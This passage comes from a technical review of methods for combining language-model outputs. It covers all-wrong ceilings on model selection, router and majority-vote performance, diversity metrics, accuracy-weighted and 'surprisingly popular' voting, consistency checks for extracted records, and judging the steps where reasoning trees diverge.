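With π = 5% and α₀ = 20%, β is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for ten. Adding more models after that barely lowers β, because every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong. A forecast based on correlations can miss this 5% floor, because the usual statistical model assumes that questions vary smoothly in difficulty, which implies that β keeps falling towards zero as the ensemble grows.

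### Measurements on 67 models

Chen measured β on models from 21 developers, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Not every model took every test:

| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level of a similar set) | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% |
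| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% |

On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6%. A perfect selector would have scored 94.8%, since every model got the remaining 5.2% of questions wrong. Chen's statistical model used the correlations between models to predict this failure rate, β, and gave 2.1%. When he fitted a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs of models, the prediction rose to 2.3%, still less than half the observed rate. The prediction was accurate for two models, but the shortfall grew steadily as he added more, as would happen if a small set of questions were too hard for all of them.

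The gap between the observed and predicted β depends on which correlation is used. Chen estimated the correlation in the underlying difficulty that the right-or-wrong scores reflect. It was 0.78, which makes the observed β 2.5 times larger than predicted. An earlier version of his analysis used the ordinary correlation between the scores themselves, which was 0.53 and makes the observed β look 32 times larger than predicted.

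These rates rest on few questions, and the 95% interval for β on MATH-500 runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even at the lower end, no selection rule can score above 97.0% or improve on the best model by more than 13.4 points. Chen proposes doing this calculation on a set of graded questions before building a router.

The all-wrong rate also depends on how the models are run and graded. Chen's ceiling of 94.8% on MATH-500 is lower than the 98% that Loo measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone on the same benchmark, so current models could probably answer some of the 17 questions. Chen left out models built for long reasoning and graded the answers with a program that matched them to the key. An earlier version of the program had misjudged the accuracy of one wordy model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 percentage points. Answer keys can also be wrong, as they were for several MMLU-Pro questions that nearly all models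 "missed". It is worth reading the questions that all the models failed before treating β as a limit on what models can do.

The two GPQA results differ because of the format. Chen removed the answer options from the same science questions and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. All 18 models then failed on 10 of the 79 questions, whereas in multiple-choice form at least one model had answered each of them correctly. The share of questions that every model failed depended on how strict the panel was, ranging from 3.8% if one judge had to accept an answer to 24.1% if all five did.

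Lucky guesses explain much of the difference. If 52 models picked at random among four options, the chance of all of them being wrong would be less than one in a million. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence of what the models know. The perfect selector's 100% is also an unrealistic target, because a real selector would have no good reason to choose a lucky guess over the other answers.

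### How much of the gain routers and votes achieve

Chen also tested how much of the available gain a router can capture. He used 15 recent models and 480 fairly easy questions. The best overall model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, which left 4.4 points to gain. A router trained on the wording of the questions captured 9% of this gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two other, more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best overall model. GPT-5 mini, given each question and a description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

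Chen concludes that when models disagree, the question alone gives little indication of which one will be right. The test was narrow, with few questions to learn from and little to gain. A router also chooses before any model has answered, whereas a method that compares the candidate answers has more information. The routers' failure therefore doesn't show that such a method would fail.

Plain majority votes among unequal models did worse on average than the best model in the group. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. The vote scored an average of 2 points below the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro.

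Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found much the same with 30 models and 356 MMLU-Pro questions. In all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models, a perfect selector would have beaten the best member. Among the groups of three, however, a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of cases. This comparison slightly favours the best member, because it was chosen and scored on the same questions. When Kim chose that member on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the vote won in 19% of cases.

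### Diversity scores that mostly restate accuracy

The main purpose of Kim's audit was to find out whether common measures of diversity predict which groups gain from voting. He compared five measures with the gain over the best member, first directly and then after controlling for the accuracy of the best member and the average accuracy of the group. The results for groups of three were:

| Measure, averaged over pairs except for focal diversity | Variation explained by accuracy | Correlation with gain | Same, controlling for accuracy |
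|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model wrong ("strict diversity") | 99% | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Exactly one model wrong (disagreement) | 92% | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Both models wrong (double fault) | 86% | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Both wrong, as a share of questions that at least one gets wrong | 56% | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | 45% | −0.54 | +0.05 |

LLM-TOPLA uses a measure called focal diversity to shortlist the most diverse subset of models. Focal diversity is high when the other models in a group tend to be right on the questions that one model gets wrong.

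In the direct correlations, groups whose members disagreed more gained less from voting, and groups whose errors overlapped more gained more. This is not good evidence that diversity hurts, because weak models make more mistakes and therefore disagree more with everyone. "Strict diversity" had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the group's average error rate, so picking members by this score would mostly mean picking bad models.

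Part of the problem is arithmetic. For any two models,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share on which exactly one is wrong.

If two models are each 80% accurate, and on 20% of questions exactly one of them is wrong, then both are wrong on another 10%. If exactly one is wrong on 30%, both are wrong on 5%. At a fixed accuracy, the rate of such disagreements therefore determines the rate of shared errors, and when one is lower the other is higher.

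After the controls, only the double-fault rate gave a stable result. The more often two members were wrong together, the less the group gained from voting, whichever method Kim used to control for accuracy. The apparent benefit of strict diversity shrank from +0.34 to +0.09 under a more flexible control and disappeared in a smaller pool of 16 models. The double-fault rate still had limited practical value, because its link with the gain was weak on hard questions and it was poor at predicting in which groups voting would beat the best member on new questions. Given one such group and one in which voting did not win, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

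### Choosing the members

Combining models that make different errors may still help. Chen ran a fairer comparison by matching the models for quality. He took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among them with votes among repeated samples of the single best model, as in the Self-MoA method. The average error correlation was 0.42 for the six models and 0.80 for the repeated samples. With three answers on each side, the mixed ensemble scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the mixed models' errors were more closely correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. These results support combining models with different errors but are not conclusive, because they come from one set of models and another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that wasn't significant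 either.

Anyone building an ensemble for voting should therefore first find models of similar accuracy, then look for differences in their errors. A group of three doesn't need a diversity score if graded questions are available. One can take the questions where the other two models outvote the best one, and count how often the two are right and how often the best model is right. If the best model is right more often, voting will lower accuracy, however diverse the group looks. The count should come from questions that weren't used to choose the models, since a group picked as the best of thousands will have done well partly by luck.

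Where graded questions are scarce, a comparison of the models' writing may help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them. If C(x) is the length of text x after compression and C(xy) the compressed length of both texts joined together, their distance is

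[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two identical texts have a distance near 0, because the second adds almost nothing to the compressed file. Two texts with no patterns in common have a distance near 1. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance due only to character frequencies, which they estimated by shuffling the texts.

They compared the result with the models' errors on ten separate benchmarks. On all ten, pairs whose texts were further apart shared fewer errors, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was −0.22. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared errors. The method could narrow a long list of models, but the effect is modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors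 than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou also studied only pairs, and β cannot be determined from pairwise measures.

Which models to combine also depends on how the ensemble chooses between their answers. Suppose the best available model misses 100 of 1,000 questions. One potential partner is 85% accurate and answers 10 of those 100 correctly, while another is 60% accurate but answers 40 of them correctly. If a test suite can recognise a right answer, the weaker partner is the better choice, because it raises the ensemble's maximum accuracy from 90% to 94%, while the stronger one raises it to 91%. In a vote, the weaker partner's many other mistakes would also count, so the stronger one would usually be safer.

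## Voting on labels and record fields, with weights drawn from the disagreements

In classification, multiple-choice questions and the extraction of records from documents, a model chooses from a fixed set of answers or fills in fixed fields. A program can therefore match the candidates exactly, and the remaining problem is how much weight to give each one. A plain vote gives a weak model's answer the same weight as a strong model's. If each model's accuracy is known, weighting the votes accordingly can improve on this.

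### The best weights for independent voters

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely in advance. Model i is right with probability pᵢ, and the models err independently. If the truth is yes, the probability of seeing a given set of votes is the product of pᵢ for every model that says yes and 1 − pᵢ for every model that says no. If the truth is no, the two factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that yes is right:

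odds of yes = ∏(yes voters) pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ÷ ∏(no voters) pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule therefore gives each model the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and returns the answer with the larger total. A model that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

In the earlier example, the three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, so their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the 90% model says yes and the other two say no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81 and is right in 80% of such cases. It would take six 60% models, all voting against the 90% model, to outweigh it. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the plain vote. With accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, the two weaker models together outweigh the stronger one, and the plain vote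 is already the best rule.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) extend the formula to K possible answers. If a model's errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers, its weight becomes log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). They prove that no other rule has higher expected accuracy if the models err independently. If all models are equally accurate, the weights are equal and the plain vote is optimal.

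Agreement between models should carry more weight when there are more options. With four options, the 90% model still outweighs two 60% models that agree with each other. With ten, the pair should win, because two independent models would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of nine. But Kim and colleagues found that language models pick the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, so the formula gives too much weight to matching votes. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options at random, which spreads each model's errors evenly over the letters, but two models can still choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible.

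### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The weights require an estimate of each model's accuracy. In annotation, graded examples are scarce, since producing labels is the purpose of the ensemble. How often the models agree can take their place. On questions with two answers, two independent models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to

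2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three models give three such equations, which determine the three accuracies if every model does better than guessing. In the example above, the 90% model agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand sides are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 and p₁ = 0.9, which is the model's true accuracy.

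The method fails when models share errors. If the two 60% models were near-copies that agreed on 90% of questions, the same calculation would put their accuracy at about 95% and the 90% model's at about 59%, so the ensemble would follow the near-copies.

Ai and colleagues estimate the models' accuracies in two ways. The first fits the accuracies to the agreement rates of all pairs of models, much as in this calculation. The second treats the ensemble's outputs as the correct answers and grades each model against them.

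Older tools for human annotators work on similar principles. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how often each annotator gives each possible label when a given label is correct, so it can detect an annotator who overuses one label. GLAD estimates an ability score for each annotator and a difficulty score for each item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends these two methods when language models agree little or when researchers suspect that a particular model is biased. But *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling texts with eleven language models, uses a plain vote. It cites earlier studies in which a plain vote beat these statistical methods when there were 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

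### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a different way to overrule a majority. In their method for human crowds, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule returns the answer that gets more votes than the crowd predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say "yes", but the crowd's average prediction is that 75% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 25%, so the rule returns "no", which is right. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, whereas those who say Philadelphia expect most people to agree with them.

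Ai and colleagues adapt this to language models without asking for predictions. Over many ungraded questions, they record how often one model gives each answer when another gives a particular answer. For a new question, they use these rates to estimate how many votes each answer would get, then subtract that estimate from the actual count.

They prove that if models err independently and all do better than guessing, the right answer's expected lead is smaller under the surprisingly popular rule than under a plain count. The case of two possible answers shows why, because the rule then reduces to a weighted vote. Let cᵢ be the average of 2a − 1 over the other models, where a is the rate at which model i agrees with each of them. The rule gives model i a weight of 1 − cᵢ, so models that often agree with the others count for less. But when models err independently, frequent agreement is a sign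 of accuracy, so the rule gives the least weight to the best models.

The paper's own rule, inverse surprising popularity, calculates the expected votes as if each of the other models had given a different answer. With two possible answers, this changes the weight to 1 + cᵢ. In the paper's example, two models are always right (c = 1/3) and two guess (c = 0). When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The surprisingly popular rule gives the accurate models 2/3 of a vote each and picks the wrong answer, while the inverse rule gives them 4/3 each and picks the right one. Over all questions, the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time, the plain vote with random tie-breaking 87.5%, and the inverse rule 100%.

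The inverse rule stays close to majority voting. On a question with two answers, if every model does better than guessing, the weights lie between 1 and 2, so one model cannot outvote two. With three models the rule always returns the majority's answer, and with four the weights matter only when the vote is tied. Unlike the log-odds weights, the inverse rule cannot let a model that is 90% accurate outvote two that are 60% accurate.

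### Delegating votes between groups of samples

Repeated runs of one model have the same average accuracy, so weighting by accuracy cannot distinguish them. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) instead uses how firmly a group of runs agrees and how similar its reasoning is to that of other groups.

One experiment draws 128 answers from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divides them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group keeps more of its vote the more its eight answers agree, and passes the rest to other groups, giving more to those whose written reasoning is similar to its own. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until every vote has settled on an answer.

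On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten reached their answer through unrelated reasoning, while the six used similar reasoning. The majority groups therefore gave 53% of their transferred votes to the minority, which gave 48% of its transferred votes to the majority. The right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues derive when such a reversal happens. Let k groups support answer A and m groups support B, with k larger than m. Each group on side A keeps a share α_A of its vote and sends a fraction λ_A of the rest to the other side, and likewise for B. The minority answer wins if

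(k + m) × [λ_A(1 − α_A)/α_A − λ_B(1 − α_B)/α_B] > k − m.

In the philosophy example, the left side of the inequality is 5.4 and the right side is 4. The inequality does not depend on which answer is true. On an engineering question tied at seven groups each, the groups with the wrong answer had more internal agreement, and delegation selected their answer.

Across the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group was right on 44.7% of the questions, so delegation achieved more than a third of the possible gain. But the comparison counted every tied majority vote as wrong, and breaking those ties at random would have narrowed the gap. Almost all of the improvement came from the confidence signal. None of Althoubi's confidence-weighted votes beat a plain count, so the result needs testing on stronger models.

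### Weights by subject and trained aggregators

One overall accuracy figure hides the fact that a model may be good at law and bad at chemistry. Cohen, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *DFPE*, choose and weight models separately for each subject, using a small set of graded questions:

- They convert each model's answers into numerical vectors that represent meaning, and average them into a "fingerprint" of how the model responds.
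- They group models with similar fingerprints, discard the least accurate ones and keep the best model in each group.
- They give each remaining model a weight of exp(5 × accuracy on that subject), so a model that is 10 points more accurate counts 1.65 times as much.

The accuracy estimates are rough. MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, has 1,540 validation questions for 57 subjects, or about 27 per subject. With so few questions, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 9 points, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the ten models in the pool.

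A trained aggregator learns from graded examples which patterns of disagreement point to which answer. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) describes each candidate by its similarity to the others, the size of its cluster, another model's score for the quality of its reasoning, its stated confidence and the past accuracy of the model that wrote it. A neural network then estimates the probability that each candidate is right. Removing the similarity and cluster features from a simpler version of the aggregator lowered performance by 5.1 percentage points, more than removing any other group of features.

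*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives its aggregator the text being labelled. The task is to decide whether a paragraph in a company's accounts complies with a rule from the international accounting standards, breaks it or falls outside it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 20,000 pairs of rules and paragraphs and disagreed on 44% of them. Each model had its own bias; GPT-4.1, for example, chose the label "not complied" too often. Human analysts labelled the disputed pairs, and a classifier trained on their labels learned when to override each model.

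### Comparison with the best single model

The table compares these methods with the best single model and a plain vote. Ai and colleagues used four models, Cohen and colleagues used ten, and Kallem used three, as did Akasukpe and colleagues. The task in UltraFeedback is to predict which of two responses a reader would prefer, and in ARMMAN it is to predict which mothers will drop out of a health programme run by phone. AGIEval contains exam questions.

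| Task | Best single model | Plain vote | Weighted or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (four models) | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% |
| MMLU (four models) | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| ARMMAN (four models) | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% |
| MMLU (ten models) | 70.8% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| AGIEval (ten models) | 50.2% | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten models) | 54.3% | 55.7% | 71.4% |
| Average of four small benchmarks (three models) | 55.6% | 52.2% | 60.3% |
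| Disputed accounting labels (three models, F1 score) | 71.3% | 67.1% | 81.7% |

The plain vote trails the best single model in six of the eight rows, while the weighted or trained vote beats it in seven. The size of the advantage is much less certain.

Ai and colleagues report gains of about half a percentage point over the best model, but on MMLU GPT-4o alone did better than any combination. Their method needs no graded questions, though, and without those a user would not know to choose GPT-4o. Their weights help most where the models share a mistake. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the plain vote scored 17.2%, the inverse rule 18.7% and the estimated accuracy weights 24.8%.

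On MMLU, Cohen and colleagues' method beat a vote weighted by each model's overall accuracy by only 0.4 points, and removing any one part of the method lowered the score by at most 1.1 points. They did not repeat this breakdown on MMLU-Pro, so the source of the 17-point gain there is unknown.

Kallem's result is weak evidence because the test sets had 200 questions each, and the paper describes a sample of 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817.

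The accounting result uses far more data, but covers only the pairs on which the models disagreed. Human analysts marked 73.9% of these "not applicable". A program that always gave that label would have an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 63%, not far below the plain vote's score. Part of the classifier's advantage may therefore come from learning that disputed rules usually don't apply. The analysts also found the cases difficult, and on a sample that several of them labelled, two analysts agreed 66% of the time.

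### Treating disagreement as an error

*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoRE, which does the opposite and lowers the weight of tokens and models that disagree with the rest. It works during inference, when several models choose each token together. One main model supplies the vocabulary, and the software maps the assistant models' tokens onto it, sometimes incorrectly. When two models were writing "epinephrine" together, the software matched the ending "rine" to the wrong token, and the ensemble wrote "epineph rine".

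CoRE averages the models' probabilities for each token. If an assistant model's probability differs from the average by δ, CoRE multiplies that probability by exp(−δ/0.5). It then weights each model by the sum of its multipliers divided by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens. A model therefore gets more weight when it is closer to the average and less uncertain.

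Across six benchmarks and four ways of mapping tokens, CoRE improved the average score by 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 with three. The largest gains came where plain averaging had lowered accuracy. With one of the mappings, adding a third model to the plain average reduced TriviaQA accuracy from 67.5% to 59.6%. CoRE raised the three-model score to 72.9%, slightly above the best single model's 72.1%. On MMLU, every ensemble with CoRE scored below the best single model. These results suggest that CoRE mainly removes mapping errors and the influence of weak models.

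But the same formula can suppress a correct minority. Suppose only two tokens are possible, X and Y. The main model and one assistant each give X a probability of 60%, and a second assistant gives Y 75%. The plain average favours Y by 51.7% to 48.3%. CoRE multiplies the dissenting assistant's probabilities by 0.63 and the other assistant's by 0.79. After weighting, X leads by 51.3% to 48.7%, so if Y is right, CoRE has turned a correct output into an error.

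A dissenter that gave Y 90% would still have won, because its low entropy would have raised its weight. A right answer is most likely to be outvoted when the model giving it is only moderately sure. The average gains reported by Zeng and colleagues do not show how often this happens.

### Votes in annotation and screening

Studies of data labelling often compare a vote with the average model, which is easier to beat than the best one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a vote across models raised agreement with human coders by 0.07 over the average model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A vote among the human coders had a similar effect, 0.08.

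Comparisons with individual models are less favourable. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on harmful election posts, found that a three-model vote usually agreed better with human labels than single models did. But one small Llama model was better at recognising speculation, and a vote of five models did slightly worse than a vote of three. On Romanian biology questions in *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a vote of three leading models scored 71.9% on single-answer questions, while one of the three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 73.3% alone. Gemini also scored higher than the vote on multiple-answer questions (58.5% to 56.0%) but lower on grouped ones (52.4% to 53.4%).

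*Local LLM Ensembles for Zero-shot Portuguese Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that an ensemble improved name-finding in Portuguese texts on most datasets, especially where individual models were weak, but did worse than individual models on one dataset, HAREM.

Even a clear gain may not justify the extra running time. *An Automated LLM-based Pipeline for Asset-Level Database Creation to Assess Deforestation Impact* (2025) reports its best F1 score from a trained aggregator but keeps a single model, because the aggregator took nearly 20 times as long.

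Screening papers for a systematic review is different because missing a relevant paper is worse than keeping an irrelevant one. A reviewer can discard an irrelevant paper in minutes but may never find a relevant one that the screening missed. If two independent models each catch 90% of relevant papers and reject 90% of irrelevant ones, keeping every paper that either model flags catches 99% of the relevant papers and rejects 81% of the irrelevant ones. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* reports the same trade-off with an ensemble of four models, which caught more relevant papers but rejected fewer irrelevant ones.

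### Records whose fields depend on one another

In a structured record, the fields can provide evidence about each other. Suppose an invoice lists two items at 40 and 60 and tax of 20. Three models extract these amounts correctly, but two give the total as 100 and one gives 120. A majority vote returns 100, but the items and tax add up to 120. Checking the total against this sum resolves the conflict in favour of the minority, without any estimate of the models' accuracy. The check can mislead if the extracted record is incomplete. For example, if all three models had missed a discount of 20, the correct total would be 100.

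Dependence between fields also creates a problem for voting. A program that votes on each field separately can build a record that no model proposed and that contradicts itself. The simplest case has three models judging whether a is true, whether b is true, and whether both are:

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
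| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts a and b separately and rejects "a and b". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can also happen with amounts. If three models read an invoice's net price, tax and total as (100, 20, 120), (100, 10, 110) and (90, 20, 110), each reading adds up, but the field-by-field majority is (100, 20, 110), where the net price and tax don't add up to the total.

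One remedy is to vote on the net price and tax and then add them, which gives a total of 120. But two of the three models read the total as 110, and the program cannot tell from the votes alone whether they misread the total or one of the other amounts, so it has to check the document again.

Another remedy is to vote on complete outputs. In *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026), three models divide scanned pages of mathematical reviews into separate documents. The program accepts an output if two models produce exactly the same one, and otherwise uses the output of the model that did best in validation. The result is always one that a model proposed, although two weaker models can outvote the best one by making the same mistake. Exact matches also become rare in long records. A model that gets each of 20 fields right 95% of the time, independently,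 gets the whole record right only 36% of the time.

Fang, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers*, extracted laser designs from 42 scientific papers. Each design has a sequence of layers whose materials, thicknesses and chemical compositions have to match. Voting and a trained combination both scored slightly below the best single model. Fang and colleagues attribute this to field-by-field voting, which separated materials from their compositions. Their pipeline instead checks a record against rules, for example that the lists of materials and thicknesses are equally long, and sends any faulty field back to the model with an explanation.

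Such rules catch only some errors. In *ExtractBench* (2026), 90% of the extracted sports records had a valid format, but only 12.5% of their fields passed the test, partly because the scoring was strict about nested lists.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured how often outputs assembled from several models contradict each other. The outputs were probabilities for related events, such as the possible winners of an election, and a random draw decided which of four models supplied each one. Kotawala first made every model's own forecasts consistent, so any contradiction came from mixing them. Of 1,876 such combinations, the share with a contradiction was:

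- 94% where exactly one of several outcomes had to happen
- 66% for an event and its opposite
- 43% for two events and "at least one of them"
- 33% for two events and "both of them"

A group of stronger models still produced contradictions in 98% of the cases where exactly one outcome had to happen, but the average size of the contradiction fell by 39%.

The repair replaces the probabilities with the nearest set that satisfies the rules, measured by squared distance. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that the largest flotation of an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a different sector. Their estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1, so the repair subtracts 0.375 from each. This made forecasts more accurate for three of the four kinds of relation and had no clear effect on the fourth, "at least one of them". Asking a language model to reconcile the numbers also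 removed most of the inconsistency, but made 7 of 100 cases worse. Averaging complete forecasts from all the models avoids the problem, since an average of consistent forecasts is consistent, but every model then has to answer every question.

Kotawala's repair suits probabilities because, unlike the amounts on an invoice, they can move slightly without losing their meaning. Applied to the record (100, 20, 110), it would return a net price of 96.67, tax of 16.67 and a total of 113.33. These amounts add up correctly, but none of them matches what any model read.

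## Finding the step at which candidates part ways and judging it

A vote compares only the final answers. When candidates include their reasoning, a program can also compare the steps and look for the divergence point, the first step at which candidates that had reasoned alike differ. In the shoe-shop example, answers A and B first differ at the discount, so a judge can focus on that step.

Language models often overlook mistakes in a long solution, but judge a doubtful step better when it is pointed out to them. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used disagreements between solutions to find such steps. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and grade each one as right or wrong up to 50 times. If the three best solutions had nearly equal grades but different answers, the model compared them in pairs. In each comparison, it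 listed the points where the two solutions diverged and decided which solution was right at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most pairings became the output.

| Correct answers | Majority vote | Grading alone | Grading and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 questions) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
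| AIME 2024 (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, grading alone did slightly worse than a vote. The model gave its top three solutions an average grade of nearly 90%, so the grades barely distinguished them, and all of the gain came from the comparisons. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The full procedure would have cost about $650 for one AIME question at the prices of the time, or about $200 if the program discarded weak solutions early.

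### From written solutions to a tree

Zhao and colleagues left it to the model to find the divergence points. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find them with a program. Their method, AgentAuditor, replaces the final vote in systems where several models exchange messages before answering. It arranges the models' solutions in a tree:

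1. A program splits each solution into short steps, ideally with one calculation, fact or inference in each.
2. An embedding model turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The program inserts the solutions one at a time, starting from an empty root. It compares each new step with the steps that already follow the current position, using cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). If the closest match reaches a threshold τ, the new step joins it. Otherwise the new step starts a branch.
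4. Every step in the tree keeps a list of the models whose solutions pass through it.

A position followed by two or more different steps is a fork, and a judge model has to choose between the branches.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about pizza. Kate's six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8. The friends eat 36 slices of cheese and 24 of pepperoni, so Kate needs 36/12 + 24/8 = 6 pizzas. Of three models, one adds the two kinds of slices together, one counts Kate as a seventh eater, and one gets the right answer. In simplified form, the tree has two forks:

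| | First fork | Second fork |
|---|---|---|
| Shared history | Find the number of slices, then convert to pizzas | Count cheese and pepperoni separately |
| Wrong branch | 6 + 4 = 10 slices per friend | Multiply by seven eaters |
| Right branch | 6 cheese and 4 pepperoni slices per friend | Multiply by six friends |
| What settles it | The two kinds of pizza have different numbers of slices | The question counts only what the friends eat |

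The judge can settle both forks without working out how many pizzas Kate needs. Once it has chosen the right branch at each fork, only the third model's solution is left.

The result depends on the threshold. A low threshold may merge "7 × 6 = 42 slices" and "6 × 6 = 36 slices" because the sentences are almost the same, which hides the conflict from the judge. A high threshold separates steps that differ only in wording. Two solutions that deal with cheese and pepperoni in a different order may also fork, although they don't contradict each other. Yang and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.5 and 1 and chose among them using validation data.

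### What the judge reads

For each fork, the program gives the judge the question, the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps of each branch, stopping early if a branch forks again. The judge looks for correct facts and arithmetic, sound logic, respect for the conditions in the question, justified assumptions and concise reasoning. It picks a branch, and the program moves to the next fork on that branch.

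Reading packets uses fewer tokens than reading every solution. AgentAuditor used an average of 973 tokens per question for the final decision, compared with 1,762 for a plain judge that read all the solutions and 2,046 for a model that was given the solutions and solved the problem again. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the solutions.

However, a short window can miss an error. If only one model's solution continues along the chosen branch, there are no more forks to judge, so an error outside the window reaches the output. An early mistake by the judge can also permanently eliminate the right answer. If a judge is right 90% of the time at each fork, independently, it judges three forks in a row correctly only 73% of the time.

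AgentAuditor can therefore keep several plausible branches, a method called beam search. If the surviving branches end in the same answer, the program returns it. If they don't, the judge either compares them again or solves the problem itself and looks for a matching answer. If that fails, the program returns the answer with the most support. The revised paper makes beam search optional, although in an earlier version accuracy fell without it.

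### Training the judge to look past the majority

The packet given to the judge also lists how many models back each branch and which final answers they reached. The judge is instructed to choose by the quality of the reasoning, but it may still side with the larger group. Yang and colleagues try to train the judge to avoid this, using a method they call Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization.

The training examples come from questions with known answers. For each one, a program finds the earliest relevant fork between a branch that leads to the right answer and one that leads to a wrong answer. It stores the packet x, the right choice y₊ and the wrong choice y₋. The judge then learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, which minimises the average of

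−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the judge gives to a choice, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the judge, made before training, gives to the same choice, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how closely the judge stays to the frozen copy. When training starts, the judge and the frozen copy are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right choice and halves that of the wrong one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22.

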